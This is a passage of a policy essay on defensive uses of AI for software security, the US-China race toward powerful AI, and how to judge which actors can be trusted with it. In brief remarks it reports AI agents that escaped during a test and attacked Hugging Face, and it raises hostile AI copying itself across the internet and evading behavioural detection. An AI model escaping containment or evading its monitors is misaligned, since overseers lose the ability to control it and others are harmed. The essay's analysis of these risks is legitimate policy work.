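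Attackers don't yet seem to have exploited many of these flaws. VulnCheck has linked 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, and has seen attackers exploit two of them. Garrity takes this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. But the number would also be low if Glasswing were working, because its aim was to fix flaws before anyone exploited them.

Companies that repair their own code have done much better. In three weeks, customers patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model than Mythos. Anthropic says they were fast largely because they didn't have to wait for volunteers. OpenAI's Codex Security has scanned more than 30,000 codebases since March, and people have marked over 70,000 of its findings as fixed, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak securing the world*. Both companies are describing their own products, but their figures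 suggest that having staff with the authority to change the code may matter more than having the most powerful model.

The results of early access to Astra are harder to judge, because there doesn't seem to be a public count of what the testers have fixed. OpenAI first gave Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group that included the US government and companies protecting critical infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI declined to name them and sees defensive security as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* says only that trusted customers used an earlier model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, "to great success".

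Both companies have begun funding access for defenders who couldn't otherwise afford it. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for local governments, community banks and others. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, part of it intended for patching. Judging by Glasswing, volunteers may need paid help with repairs more than another scanner.

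### Could the defence become the threat?

A system that can find a flaw can usually help someone exploit it, as Astra's two unreported flaws show. One answer is to give defenders the model's results without direct access to the model. Since August, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security have been able to use Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, to scan code they own. They receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but they can't ask Mythos to write an attack. A person must approve each fix. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than direct access.

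This is a good answer to misuse by customers, but it does nothing about misuse by the developer, or by a government or thief who gets hold of the model itself. Some defenders also test their networks by attacking them, so they need more than a list of fixes.

A rival government has even less reason to be reassured. On 2 November, Anthropic knew of about 4,450 reported flaws that were still unpatched, many in software used worldwide. Because Anthropic also works closely with the US government, a Chinese official could reasonably see those reports as a stockpile of ways into Chinese computers, even if Anthropic intends to have every flaw fixed.

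The ledger offers a little reassurance. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint that outsiders can later use to check that Anthropic hasn't changed the details. But a fingerprint can't prove that a company has listed everything it found. Publishing the fix is more convincing, because a patch to open-source software protects servers in China as well as in the United States.

Bengio's proposal would be harder for China to trust. His *NAIAC written statement* (Bengio, 2023) suggests that the participating countries might be the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Their laboratories would do classified research and work closely with national security agencies. To Beijing, that would look very much like a military programme. He does say that the first priority should be talks with China, including a commitment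 not to use powerful AI for military attacks. That would help, but neither side could easily check what the other's secret laboratories were doing.

The most serious objection to defensive AI is that a defender strong enough to stop every threat could also overpower everyone else. Bengio agrees that a few people in control of superhuman AI would be a major threat to democracy. He wants several laboratories of similar ability, so that the others could respond if one of them lost control of its AI or was taken over by people who would misuse it. But each laboratory would be another place where a dangerous system could escape or be stolen.

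The power a defensive AI needs depends on its task. Repairing a hospital's software requires access to that software but no authority over anyone else. Hunting down a hostile AI that has copied itself across the internet could mean entering thousands of other people's computers and shutting some of them down. The case for repair is much stronger, and repairs can begin before anyone decides who should be allowed to hunt down hostile AIs.

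### Adapting before a capability spreads

In an April 2025 essay, "Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse", Helen Toner, a CSET researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that society should concentrate on adapting to dangerous AI capabilities because it can't keep them from spreading for long. The first model with a new capability is very expensive to develop, but others soon match it for much less. To stop the spread, governments would therefore have to monitor smaller and smaller computers, as they would to enforce a cap on chips.

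Toner calls the time between the first such model and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and says governments should use it to prepare. Project Glasswing puts almost exactly this idea into practice. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, so the buffer could end between December 2026 and June 2027. At the present rate of repair, many of the open-source flaws will still be unfixed when it ends.

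This suggests that slowing the spread of a capability can still be worthwhile, though it isn't a reason to give up on adaptation. Six more months might let maintainers fix several hundred more flaws. The case for delay is stronger in biology, where six months may not be enough to build a vaccine factory. Toner's objection is strongest against restrictions meant to last indefinitely.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, would go further and change which technologies people build. In his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", he proposed "d/acc", in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic and "acc" for acceleration. He wants society to speed up inventions that protect people without giving anyone power over them. His examples include secure software, better ventilation against airborne disease, and tools that help people judge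 whether a claim is true.

Buterin and Bengio both want better defences, but they disagree about who should hold them. Buterin distrusts plans to put the most powerful AI in a few trusted hands, and prefers protection that many people can use and inspect. His approach suits defences that still work when the enemy understands them, such as air filters. The secrecy Bengio favours makes more sense for a system that detects hostile AI by its behaviour, since an AI that knew which behaviours trigger detection could avoid them.

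Defensive acceleration also has to keep pace with AI. Ventilating a country's schools takes years, and an AI that could improve itself might become dangerous much sooner. For this reason, Buterin suggested in January 2025 that if weaker measures such as legal liability weren't enough, governments could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two to give people more time to prepare.

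## Should democracies try to win the race first?

Defences take years to build, and a country is more likely to have those years if it is well ahead of anyone who might attack it. Many American officials and AI executives conclude that democracies should build the most powerful AI before authoritarian states do, by which they mainly mean that the United States should build it before China. Some of them also think the technology could kill everyone, so they have to explain why building it first would be safer than not building it.

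### The case for a democratic lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued at length that they should in his June 2024 essay series "Situational Awareness". He expected AGI by about 2027 and superintelligence soon after, and thought China would join the race in earnest once its leaders saw this coming. He thought "the free world's very survival will be at stake" because superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage (quoted in *Against racing to AGI*). An authoritarian victory might also be permanent. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse orders, but could replace them with robots built to obey.

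Aschenbrenner argues that a lead also gives a country time to work on safety. If two countries are level, neither can easily stop when a new model behaves strangely. A country that is a year or two ahead can use some of that time to find out what went wrong. It can also offer its rival a share of the benefits and a promise that nobody will attack it, in return for giving up the race.

Dario Amodei reached a similar conclusion in October 2024 in "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay mostly about what AI could do for medicine and prosperity. He proposed an "entente" of democracies that would secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly and keep the necessary chips from its adversaries. The entente would use AI to become militarily superior and share the benefits with countries that supported it. He hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

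The case is strongest against an American halt that nobody else joins. If China is going to build superintelligence anyway, an American halt would only remove one of the competitors, and arguably the more accountable one. (Whether a democracy would stay accountable with such power is a separate question.)

### How Amodei came to ask for a slower race

In January 2026 Amodei still wanted democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid a catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast coming changes*. In May, an Anthropic paper described what 2028 might look like with and without a commanding American lead, and urged democracies not to squander their advantage in computing power. By June Amodei was worrying about how slowly politics moves, and his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the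 talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

In September, Amodei asked the industry to slow down, but he still wanted democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. So he asked the US government to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to stop Chinese companies from smuggling chips, renting them abroad or copying American models. Beijing dismissed his proposals as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). President Trump rejected the slowdown but agreed about staying ahead of China.

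In November Amodei wrote that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. He also said he thought AI could be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't say why he believes this or how he would find out if he was wrong. He also asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included China. If so, China is his real reason for going on, and if not, the argument about authoritarian states matters less to his position than it seems to.

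### How long is the lead?

Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, according to estimates from the research group Epoch AI cited in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* Amodei said in November that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. In October 2025, Epoch estimated an average lag of only about three months for open models, which anyone can download. These include American models such as Meta's Llama, so the estimate doesn't measure China's position.

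Epoch dates models by their public release. American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, whereas Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so the real American lead is probably longer. ChinaTalk guesses that this adds about two months.

Chinese companies also owe part of their position to American ones. They can buy training materials more cheaply once American companies have finished with them, and can copy methods that others have already tested. They also use distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a 13-month lead. It thinks distillation cuts that lead by about half.

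These estimates suggest roughly how much a slowdown would shorten the lead. Each step up in capability requires multiplying computing power, so if a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, each halving of that advantage removes about three months before distillation is counted. The effect on the actual lead depends on whether distillation always closes half the gap or a fixed six and a half months of it.

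| American computing power, as a multiple of China's | Lead without distillation | Lead if distillation recovers half | Lead if it recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 | 10 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| 4 | 6.5 months | 3 months | None |

ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power would erase a good part of the American lead, but probably not all of it. On these numbers, that conclusion is reasonable for a 50% cut but doubtful for a 75% cut, unless American companies also get better at preventing distillation.

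Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, but it expects distillers to find ways round them. A model that writes software also has to give the customer its code, which is excellent training material. In September Anthropic accused Alibaba of a distillation campaign of 151 million exchanges aimed at software engineering and long tasks. Writing software is also the skill an AI would need most to build its successor.

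The lead looks short when a country tries to use it to slow down. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and slows to half speed while China continues as before. China draws level after 14 months, by which time American companies have made seven months' worth of progress, so they have gained seven extra months. A complete halt would also gain seven months, but China would draw level after seven months instead of 14. In general, a country can gain exactly as much time as it has lead, and gaining all of that time uses up the lead.

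Amodei asked for an extra year or two. Seven months isn't enough for that, and he also wants to keep the lead. A slowdown would give Chinese companies less to copy, so the United States might be able to slow down for closer to the full 13 months. That would only just reach the lower end of what he wants, and it would let China catch up at the moment he considers most dangerous. A longer slowdown would require China to slow down too.

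A single American company has less time to spare than the country does. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so if one stops for half a year, another American company will probably overtake it before any Chinese one does. If every American developer matched Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, it would use up between an eighth and a quarter of an American lead of six to 12 months. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial", which it is for a company with such close rivals.

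American companies could also wait longer before releasing new models. ChinaTalk suggests that this would shrink their lead only slightly, because Chinese companies would have to wait longer to copy the newest models. But it wouldn't slow research inside American companies, and it wouldn't prevent escapes before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a test.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the American lead over China should be measured in computing power rather than months, and he puts it at nine to one. As AI does more of the work, computing power turns into researchers, experiments and workers, so the country with more of it can recover lost ground quickly. He considers the objection that China might pool its computing power when the United States can't. If four companies shared the American computing power equally, each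 would have only a little over twice as much as a single Chinese project.

### Chips as the means of staying ahead

Export controls can lengthen America's lead over China without anyone in America working faster. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips and of the machines that make them. The machines are especially hard for Chinese factories to replace, so restricting them limits how many good chips China can make. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to the chips and machines the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

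Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. If that is right, China's own chips won't replace American ones soon, although Huawei's output could still grow if Nvidia's grows faster.

The American government hasn't applied the controls consistently. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its best, to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from relying on the chip. NDTV reported in September 2026 that China was still avoiding H200s to develop its own industry, while the American ban on the most advanced chips remained. The Commerce Department's rules of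 16 November tightened the controls again.

China's reluctance to buy the H200 suggests that the controls have already led it to avoid depending on American suppliers. Supporters of the controls answer, correctly, that Chinese leaders wanted their own chip industry anyway, and add that this industry is still far behind. But a government that turns down useful chips is accepting slower progress now for more independence later, which it probably wouldn't do if it thought the next year or two would decide the race.

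Stricter controls also carry risks, because China supplies rare earths, which the United States needs for missiles and drones, and many of the components in American data centres. NDTV reports that Washington has so far avoided harsher measures against smugglers in South-East Asia and against Chinese companies that distil American models. Amodei supports three bills on chips, including the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to have a way of showing their location. Location checks would do more against smuggling than against a Chinese company that rents chips openly in another country.

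### Would the winner stay ahead?

*Against racing to AGI* doubts that arriving first would allow a country to dominate the world. Progress in AI may be a long series of steps, none of them decisive. A country at step 30 might overwhelm one at step 15 but not one at step 29. Rivals can also catch up by stealing the leader's models. The paper puts the security of leading AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale, and keeping out the most determined governments requires level five.

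A country also has to turn a clever model into weapons. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whom the paper cites, studied earlier general-purpose technologies and think it unlikely that AI will quickly bring military dominance. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from Ding's newsletter ChinAI, compares Anthropic's confidence on these matters to religious dogma. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks why Amodei treats models as decisive when factories, energy, minerals and alliances also win wars, but agrees with him that the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

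The best reply from those who favour racing is that an intelligence explosion could make a short lead decisive. If AI made research ten times faster, a lead of seven months would be worth almost six years of progress at the old pace, and a country six years ahead in every technology might well be able to dominate. This reply works only if the rival can't steal the model early in the explosion and start its own. And as Katzke and Futerman point out, the winner would find its own AI hardest to control during such a jump.

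If a seven-month lead in AI wouldn't let the United States rule the world, it wouldn't let China rule it either. Anyone who doubts that a lead would bring dominance therefore has less reason to race and less reason to worry about Chinese AI. Anyone who wants to race for dominance has to accept that China would fear an American victory as much as they fear a Chinese one, and might attack to prevent it.

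### Would China wait?

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who wrote *Against racing to AGI*, begin with the racers' view of the payoffs and change two of the numbers. These are the payoffs to one of two countries:

| Outcome | The racers' view | With the risks of a race counted | With doubts about dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
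| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The racers' version is a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that the game in the last column no longer is one, since a country gains no more by racing alone than it would if both sides held back. That is true, but it gives countries little reason to hold back. Racing is still no worse than holding back if the rival holds back, and it is better if the rival races, so a country with even a slight doubt about its rival would race.

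Their case therefore also depends on the claim that a country's choice affects what its rival does. If China would be certain to race if the United States did, racing is worth 1. Holding back is worth 3 times the chance that China would do the same, so it is the better choice if that chance is above a third. But if China had an even chance of holding back even if the United States raced, racing would be worth 2, and American restraint would have to raise that chance above two-thirds to be worthwhile. These numbers are only illustrative, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say of their own.

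They expect American restraint to have a large effect because they doubt that China is racing yet. Racers reply that China doesn't have to race to win. If the United States stopped, Chinese companies would only need to carry on as they are, and Chinese officials have publicly refused to slow down. This is a good objection to a long halt by one side. It is a weaker objection to a modest slowdown, since Chinese companies have less computing power and depend partly on American models to keep up. It doesn't apply to an agreement that both sides can check.

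### Would the lead go on safety?

Aschenbrenner's plan is to develop AI quickly now and slow down when it becomes dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing reduces the safety it is meant to provide. If a race doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models. They then reach the dangerous stage knowing less than they would have without the race, and need a longer pause.

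In a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, a developer is safe while its most capable AI stays below the level it knows how to handle. Testing can show that the developer is about to cross that line, but the warning is useful only if the developer can stop. A race makes stopping harder, so it makes much safety research less valuable.

Some of the dangers don't have technical solutions. Even a perfectly obedient AI could help its owner seize power, or frighten a rival into starting a war. Preventing either takes laws and treaties, and faster AI models don't speed up the work of legislators.

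People who favour racing reply that researchers learn more about controlling powerful AI from powerful models than from weak ones, and that powerful models may soon do much of the safety research themselves. This is plausible, and Amodei's complaint that there was little to learn from the models of 2023 supports it. But it is a reason to work with good models for a long time before building better ones, which a race prevents.

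The other reply is that only a leader can stop. Anthropic's behaviour gives this some support. It dropped its promise to pause when it had no significant lead, then delayed its next model by six weeks in November while it was among the leaders. But six weeks is much less than the year or two Amodei wants. The temptation to keep going will also be strongest when AI starts to improve itself, because each month of lead will then be worth more. A government that has spent years telling voters it must beat China may find it very hard to tell them it is stopping a few months from the finish.

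### Which defeat would be worse?

In October 2024, Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, answered Amodei's proposal for an entente. He called the competition to build AGI a "suicide race" because he expects that whichever country first builds an AI much more intelligent than people will lose control of it, and that the United States and China would then both lose to the AI.

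He would hold AI to the standards of aircraft and nuclear reactors, whose builders must estimate the risk of an accident and show that it is low enough. Meanwhile, both countries could develop AI for particular tasks as long as they could control it, and nuclear weapons would still deter them from conquering each other. Racers reply that nobody can yet calculate such a risk for AI, so the rule would amount to a ban, and China might not observe it. A very capable assistant might also help someone build the forbidden kind of AI if asked.

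Tegmark thinks that even people who consider permanent dictatorship much more likely than extinction should refuse to build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it. A dictator who loses control of his AI can't rule for ever, so anyone who puts the chance of a permanent AI dictatorship at 60% can't put the chance of losing control above 40%.

Suppose that an American sprint has a 20% chance of ending in loss of control, and that otherwise the United States wins four times out of five. China then has a 16% chance of winning. Suppose also that if the United States holds back, China goes on alone and more carefully, with a 10% chance of losing control and a 90% chance of winning. If loss of control counts as a harm of 1, and a Chinese victory is assumed to bring a permanent dictatorship with a harm of k, the expected harm is 0.2 + 0.16k for sprinting and 0.1 + 0.9k for holding back.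 Sprinting is better if k is more than about 0.14.

Racing against a rival that is certain to continue can make sense even for someone who thinks dictatorship is only a fifth as bad as extinction. But holding back can be better if the rival might stop, because neither disaster happens if it does. If k is 0.5, holding back is better as long as the chance that China would continue is below about 51%. Supporters of racing who are sure that China will never stop and critics who think it can be persuaded to stop may agree completely about how bad each disaster would be.

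Critics usually argue that extinction is worse than dictatorship because nobody can recover from it, whereas every dictatorship so far has ended. Racers answer that a dictatorship with superintelligent police might never end. If they are right, k is close to 1, and holding back makes sense in this example only if China is more likely than not to hold back too.

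## How could anyone tell who the good actors are?

Anyone who wants a particular country or company to win the race has to believe that it would use its victory well. A good actor is one that would use very powerful AI safely and for the general benefit, and keep doing so. The identification problem is that others have to pick out such an actor before they can see how it behaves with that much power.

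The definition combines four requirements. A good actor must want people outside its own circle to benefit. It must be competent at safety, because a well-meaning developer that loses control of its AI may do as much harm as a malicious one. It must answer to people who can find out what it is doing and stop it, such as voters, judges or a board of directors. And it must stay good even after it becomes too strong for any of them to stop.

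An actor can easily meet one requirement and fail another. A state laboratory, for example, could have superb engineers but answer only to a dictator. An observer who is 90% sure that a company meets each of the four requirements, and who treats them as independent, should be only 66% sure that it meets them all.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public statements | What the actor wants others to believe | Whether it means them |
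| Costly commitments | That it values something more than speed or money | Whether it would pay again at a higher price |
| Track record | How it has behaved so far, and how often its systems have failed | How it would behave with far more power |
| Outside audit | Whether its safeguards work now | What it intends, and what the auditors didn't see |
| Democratic standing | Whether citizens can remove its leaders | Its engineering, and how it would treat foreigners |

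### What a promise is worth

Every leading AI company says it wants AI to benefit humanity. This is weak evidence of good intentions, because a company with other aims would say the same thing to win over customers, recruits and regulators.

A pledge to share the benefits of AI is weak evidence that a company is good if bad companies would make it almost as often. Suppose an observer is 80% confident that a company is good, which means odds of 4 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, she multiplies those odds by the ratio of how likely a good company is to make the pledge to how likely a bad one is. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that 95% of good companies and 90% of bad ones would make it. After the pledge, her odds are 4 × 95/90, or about 4.2 to 1, and her confidence has risen to only 81%.

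If the company refused the pledge, her confidence would fall to 67%, because refusal is twice as common among bad companies. Companies therefore have a good reason to pledge, even though they gain almost no trust by doing so.

She learns more from an act that costs the company money. Suppose 60% of good companies would shelve a profitable model over a safety concern, but only 10% of bad ones would. If this company does it, the odds that it is good rise sixfold, and her confidence goes from 81% to 96%. If it keeps the model on sale, her confidence falls to 65%.

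The 10% matters a great deal. If 40% of bad companies would shelve the model instead, seeing a company do it would raise her confidence only to 86%. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed that a signal can separate two types of people if one type would lose more by sending it than they would gain. But a company that secretly wanted to dominate the world might value other people's trust more than an honest company would, and so be willing to give up more for it. A company may also lose little by the act, for instance if investors reward it.

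A company can send a better signal by giving up the means to misbehave. A company that gives an outside body the power to stop its training runs loses little if it intends to behave well, but may have to abandon its plans if it doesn't. The signal works only if the outside body can use that power in practice.

Audits can also be strong evidence, but how strong depends on the auditor. If 90% of good companies and 30% of bad ones would pass, a pass raises confidence that a company is good from 80% to 92%. If the company can choose a lenient auditor who would pass 80% of bad ones, confidence rises only to 82%. An audit mostly tests competence and present conduct, because no auditor can inspect what a chief executive would do with many obedient AI systems.

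A track record has a related weakness, because companies have so far built theirs while governments, customers and competitors could still punish them. A patient bad actor would also behave well under those conditions and change only after it had won, so good behaviour is weaker evidence of a company's intentions than bad behaviour.

### Staying good

An actor can also change. Founders retire, voters choose new presidents, and people under pressure talk themselves into exceptions, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. Suppose a good actor has a 2% chance each year of turning bad, and nobody can remove it afterwards. An observer who was 96% confident at the start that the actor was good should be only about 64% confident that it is still good after 20 years.

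| Yearly chance of turning bad | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87% | 79% | 64% |
| 2% | 79% | 64% | 43% |
| 5% | 58% | 34% | 12% |

Nobody knows the actual rate of drift, and it probably isn't constant. But at 2% a year, ten years of drift would more than undo the evidence that raised the observer's confidence from 80% to 96%. More careful vetting wouldn't help much, since at that rate even an observer who was certain at the start should be only 67% confident after 20 years.

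### Founders who didn't trust one another

OpenAI began with a version of this problem. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. That December they and several others founded OpenAI as a non-profit. Musk was especially afraid of DeepMind, Google's AI lab, and wrote in 2016 that it had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy", as quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*.

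Within two years the founders feared the same thing from each other. They were negotiating a new structure for OpenAI, and Musk wanted to be chief executive and a major shareholder. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two other co-founders, told him that this could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. Musk had said he didn't want such control, but they wrote that his conduct in the negotiations had shown the opposite.

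Sutskever and Brockman were right to give conduct more weight than statements. But these people had worked together closely, and they still couldn't agree on who was safe to put in charge. A foreign government trying to judge OpenAI from outside has much less to go on. (The emails came out because of a lawsuit, and OpenAI published some of them itself, so each side had an interest in which ones the public saw.)

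Musk left the board in 2018. The following year OpenAI set up a commercial arm, which capped investors' profits and remained under the non-profit's board. That board was supposed to be able to stop the company if it went wrong. In November 2023 it dismissed Altman, saying that he hadn't been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Whether or not they were right about Altman, their legal power to dismiss him wasn't enough to keep him out.

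OpenAI changed its structure again on 28 October 2025, when its commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. It did so after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, according to *OpenAIが非営利法人の支配下にある営利企業への組織再編を完了した* on 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a Japanese website that records companies' conduct. The site also lists OpenAI's earlier broken promise to give 20% of its computing power to a safety team. OpenAI dissolved the team, which was still short of resources, in May 2024.

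The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds about 26% of the company, and Microsoft about 27%. Pritchard (2026) points out in *Who Owns ChatGPT?* that only the Foundation appoints the board. Sources differ on how much control the Foundation has. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) describes it as still in control, while Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, writes that the non-profit board no longer has sole control.

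The Foundation's money may matter as much as its legal powers. At the end of 2025 its stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion, and it had given away about $41 million during the year. If the Foundation made OpenAI stop training new models, it would destroy much of its own wealth. Brockman has said that OpenAI wants to sell shares to the public, and Ryan expects this in 2027 (*OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*). A public sale would add many more owners with a reason to object to stopping.

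Musk sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and OpenAI had broken a commitment to remain a non-profit. According to Scripps News' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, OpenAI replied that it had never promised to stay a non-profit for ever, and that Musk was suing because he couldn't have sole control. After three weeks of testimony in 2026, the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had broken its word. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Jury Hands Victory to Sam Altman and OpenAI* reports that several witnesses had called Altman untruthful. The trial left the question of character open, even with sworn testimony and private emails as evidence.

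The restructuring is weak evidence of bad intentions. Training leading models costs billions of dollars, which a charity would struggle to raise, so a well-meaning company might have made the same change. The restructuring is stronger evidence about accountability, because it shows that a company can loosen the restraints its founders designed if keeping them becomes expensive.

Distrust has also added competitors. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly over disagreements about safety. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Each founder could sincerely think that the wrong people were running the existing laboratories, but every new laboratory added another organisation that could go ahead with work the others thought too dangerous.

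### The most optimistic one decides

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why letting each actor decide alone is dangerous even if they all mean well. Suppose several people can each carry out a project without the others' agreement. Each wants to act only if the project would do more good than harm, and each estimates its value with some random error. A harmful project then goes ahead if even one of them overestimates its value enough to think it beneficial. This becomes more likely as more people are able to act.

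If each of N people has a probability p of wrongly approving the project, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. In one of the paper's examples, the project's true value is −1 and the errors in people's estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, which makes p about 16%. The harmful project then goes ahead 29% of the time with two people, about 50% with four and 82% with ten.

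The rule for making the decision makes a large difference. These are the results for five people with the same errors, for one project worth −1 and another worth +1:

| Who decides | Harmful project goes ahead | Beneficial project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act alone | 58% | Over 99% |
| One person chosen in advance | 16% | 84% |
| A majority | 3% | 97% |
| All five must agree | Under 1% | 42% |

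The last row shows the curse in reverse. If everyone has to agree, the most pessimistic party can block a project, so good projects often fail. A treaty to halt AI has this weakness if it needs every leading state's signature. One government that is too optimistic about its own AI can block the treaty by refusing to sign, and then build the AI.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, shows how a decent person can end up in this position. In 1939 he realised that uranium might produce an enormous explosion, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he came to think that the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and he told colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues credit him with starting Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project because he concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

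Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. First, people can share their information before deciding. Second, each person can require a stronger case for acting than they would if they were alone, since the person about to act is probably the one who has overestimated the project's value most. If the true values of such projects are centred on zero and vary as much as the errors in people's estimates, four people should each act only when their estimate is above 1. This cuts the chance of the harmful project going ahead from about 50% to 9%, while the beneficial one still goes ahead 94% of the time. Third, people can defer to a law or a vote while continuing to disagree, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought".

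American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could meet to discuss the safety of the work. The moratorium held until a conference the following February produced guidelines. AI companies have more money at stake than the microbiologists did, and more of their competitors are abroad.

A vote among AI companies would also have a biased electorate. Someone who thought in 2015 that advanced AI was too dangerous to build probably didn't found a company to build it, so they wouldn't have a vote. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem in general terms and note that there may be a moral case for including everyone the project would affect.

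The model fits AI imperfectly. It assumes that a project is worth the same whoever carries it out, whereas each company tends to think superintelligence would be better in its own hands. Each company therefore has to judge its own character as well as the technology, and because people seldom underrate their own character, the curse could be worse than the model predicts. On the other hand, the model assumes that people's errors are independent. Leading laboratories read the same research and hire from the same small group of people, so they may be right or wrong together, and adding another laboratory may change little.

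Bostrom and colleagues also raise a historical objection themselves. People who defied their contemporaries are responsible for much of what is now regarded as progress. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the officials who had access to them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasises this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies discouraged independence so strongly that the curse may have been a useful correction.

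This is a good objection to a general rule of conformity, but it applies less well to superintelligence, because a society can learn from a maverick's mistake only if it survives. Thomas Austin did lasting damage to Australian farmland when he released rabbits for hunting in 1859, but Australians were still able to respond by building fences.

### What democracy ratings can add

Countries are easier to assess than companies in one respect, because scholars have been measuring how governments treat their citizens for decades. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg publishes a Liberal Democracy Index from 0 to 1. It covers elections, civil liberties, and the power of courts and legislatures to restrain the government. These are the scores for 2025 of six countries with significant AI industries, from Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026* (this Altman is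 a political scientist, David Altman):

| Country | Score | Rank among 179 countries |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0.80 | 9 |
| South Korea | 0.74 | 22 |
| United Kingdom | 0.69 | 30 |
| United States | 0.57 | 51 |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.08 | 155 |
| China | 0.04 | 171 |

The American score had been 0.75 a year earlier. V-Dem's steering committee reports that only 36 of more than 25,000 yearly scores for all countries since 1789 showed a larger fall. The committee puts the plausible range for the United States in 2025 at 0.51 to 0.62. Nord and colleagues no longer class the country as a liberal democracy.

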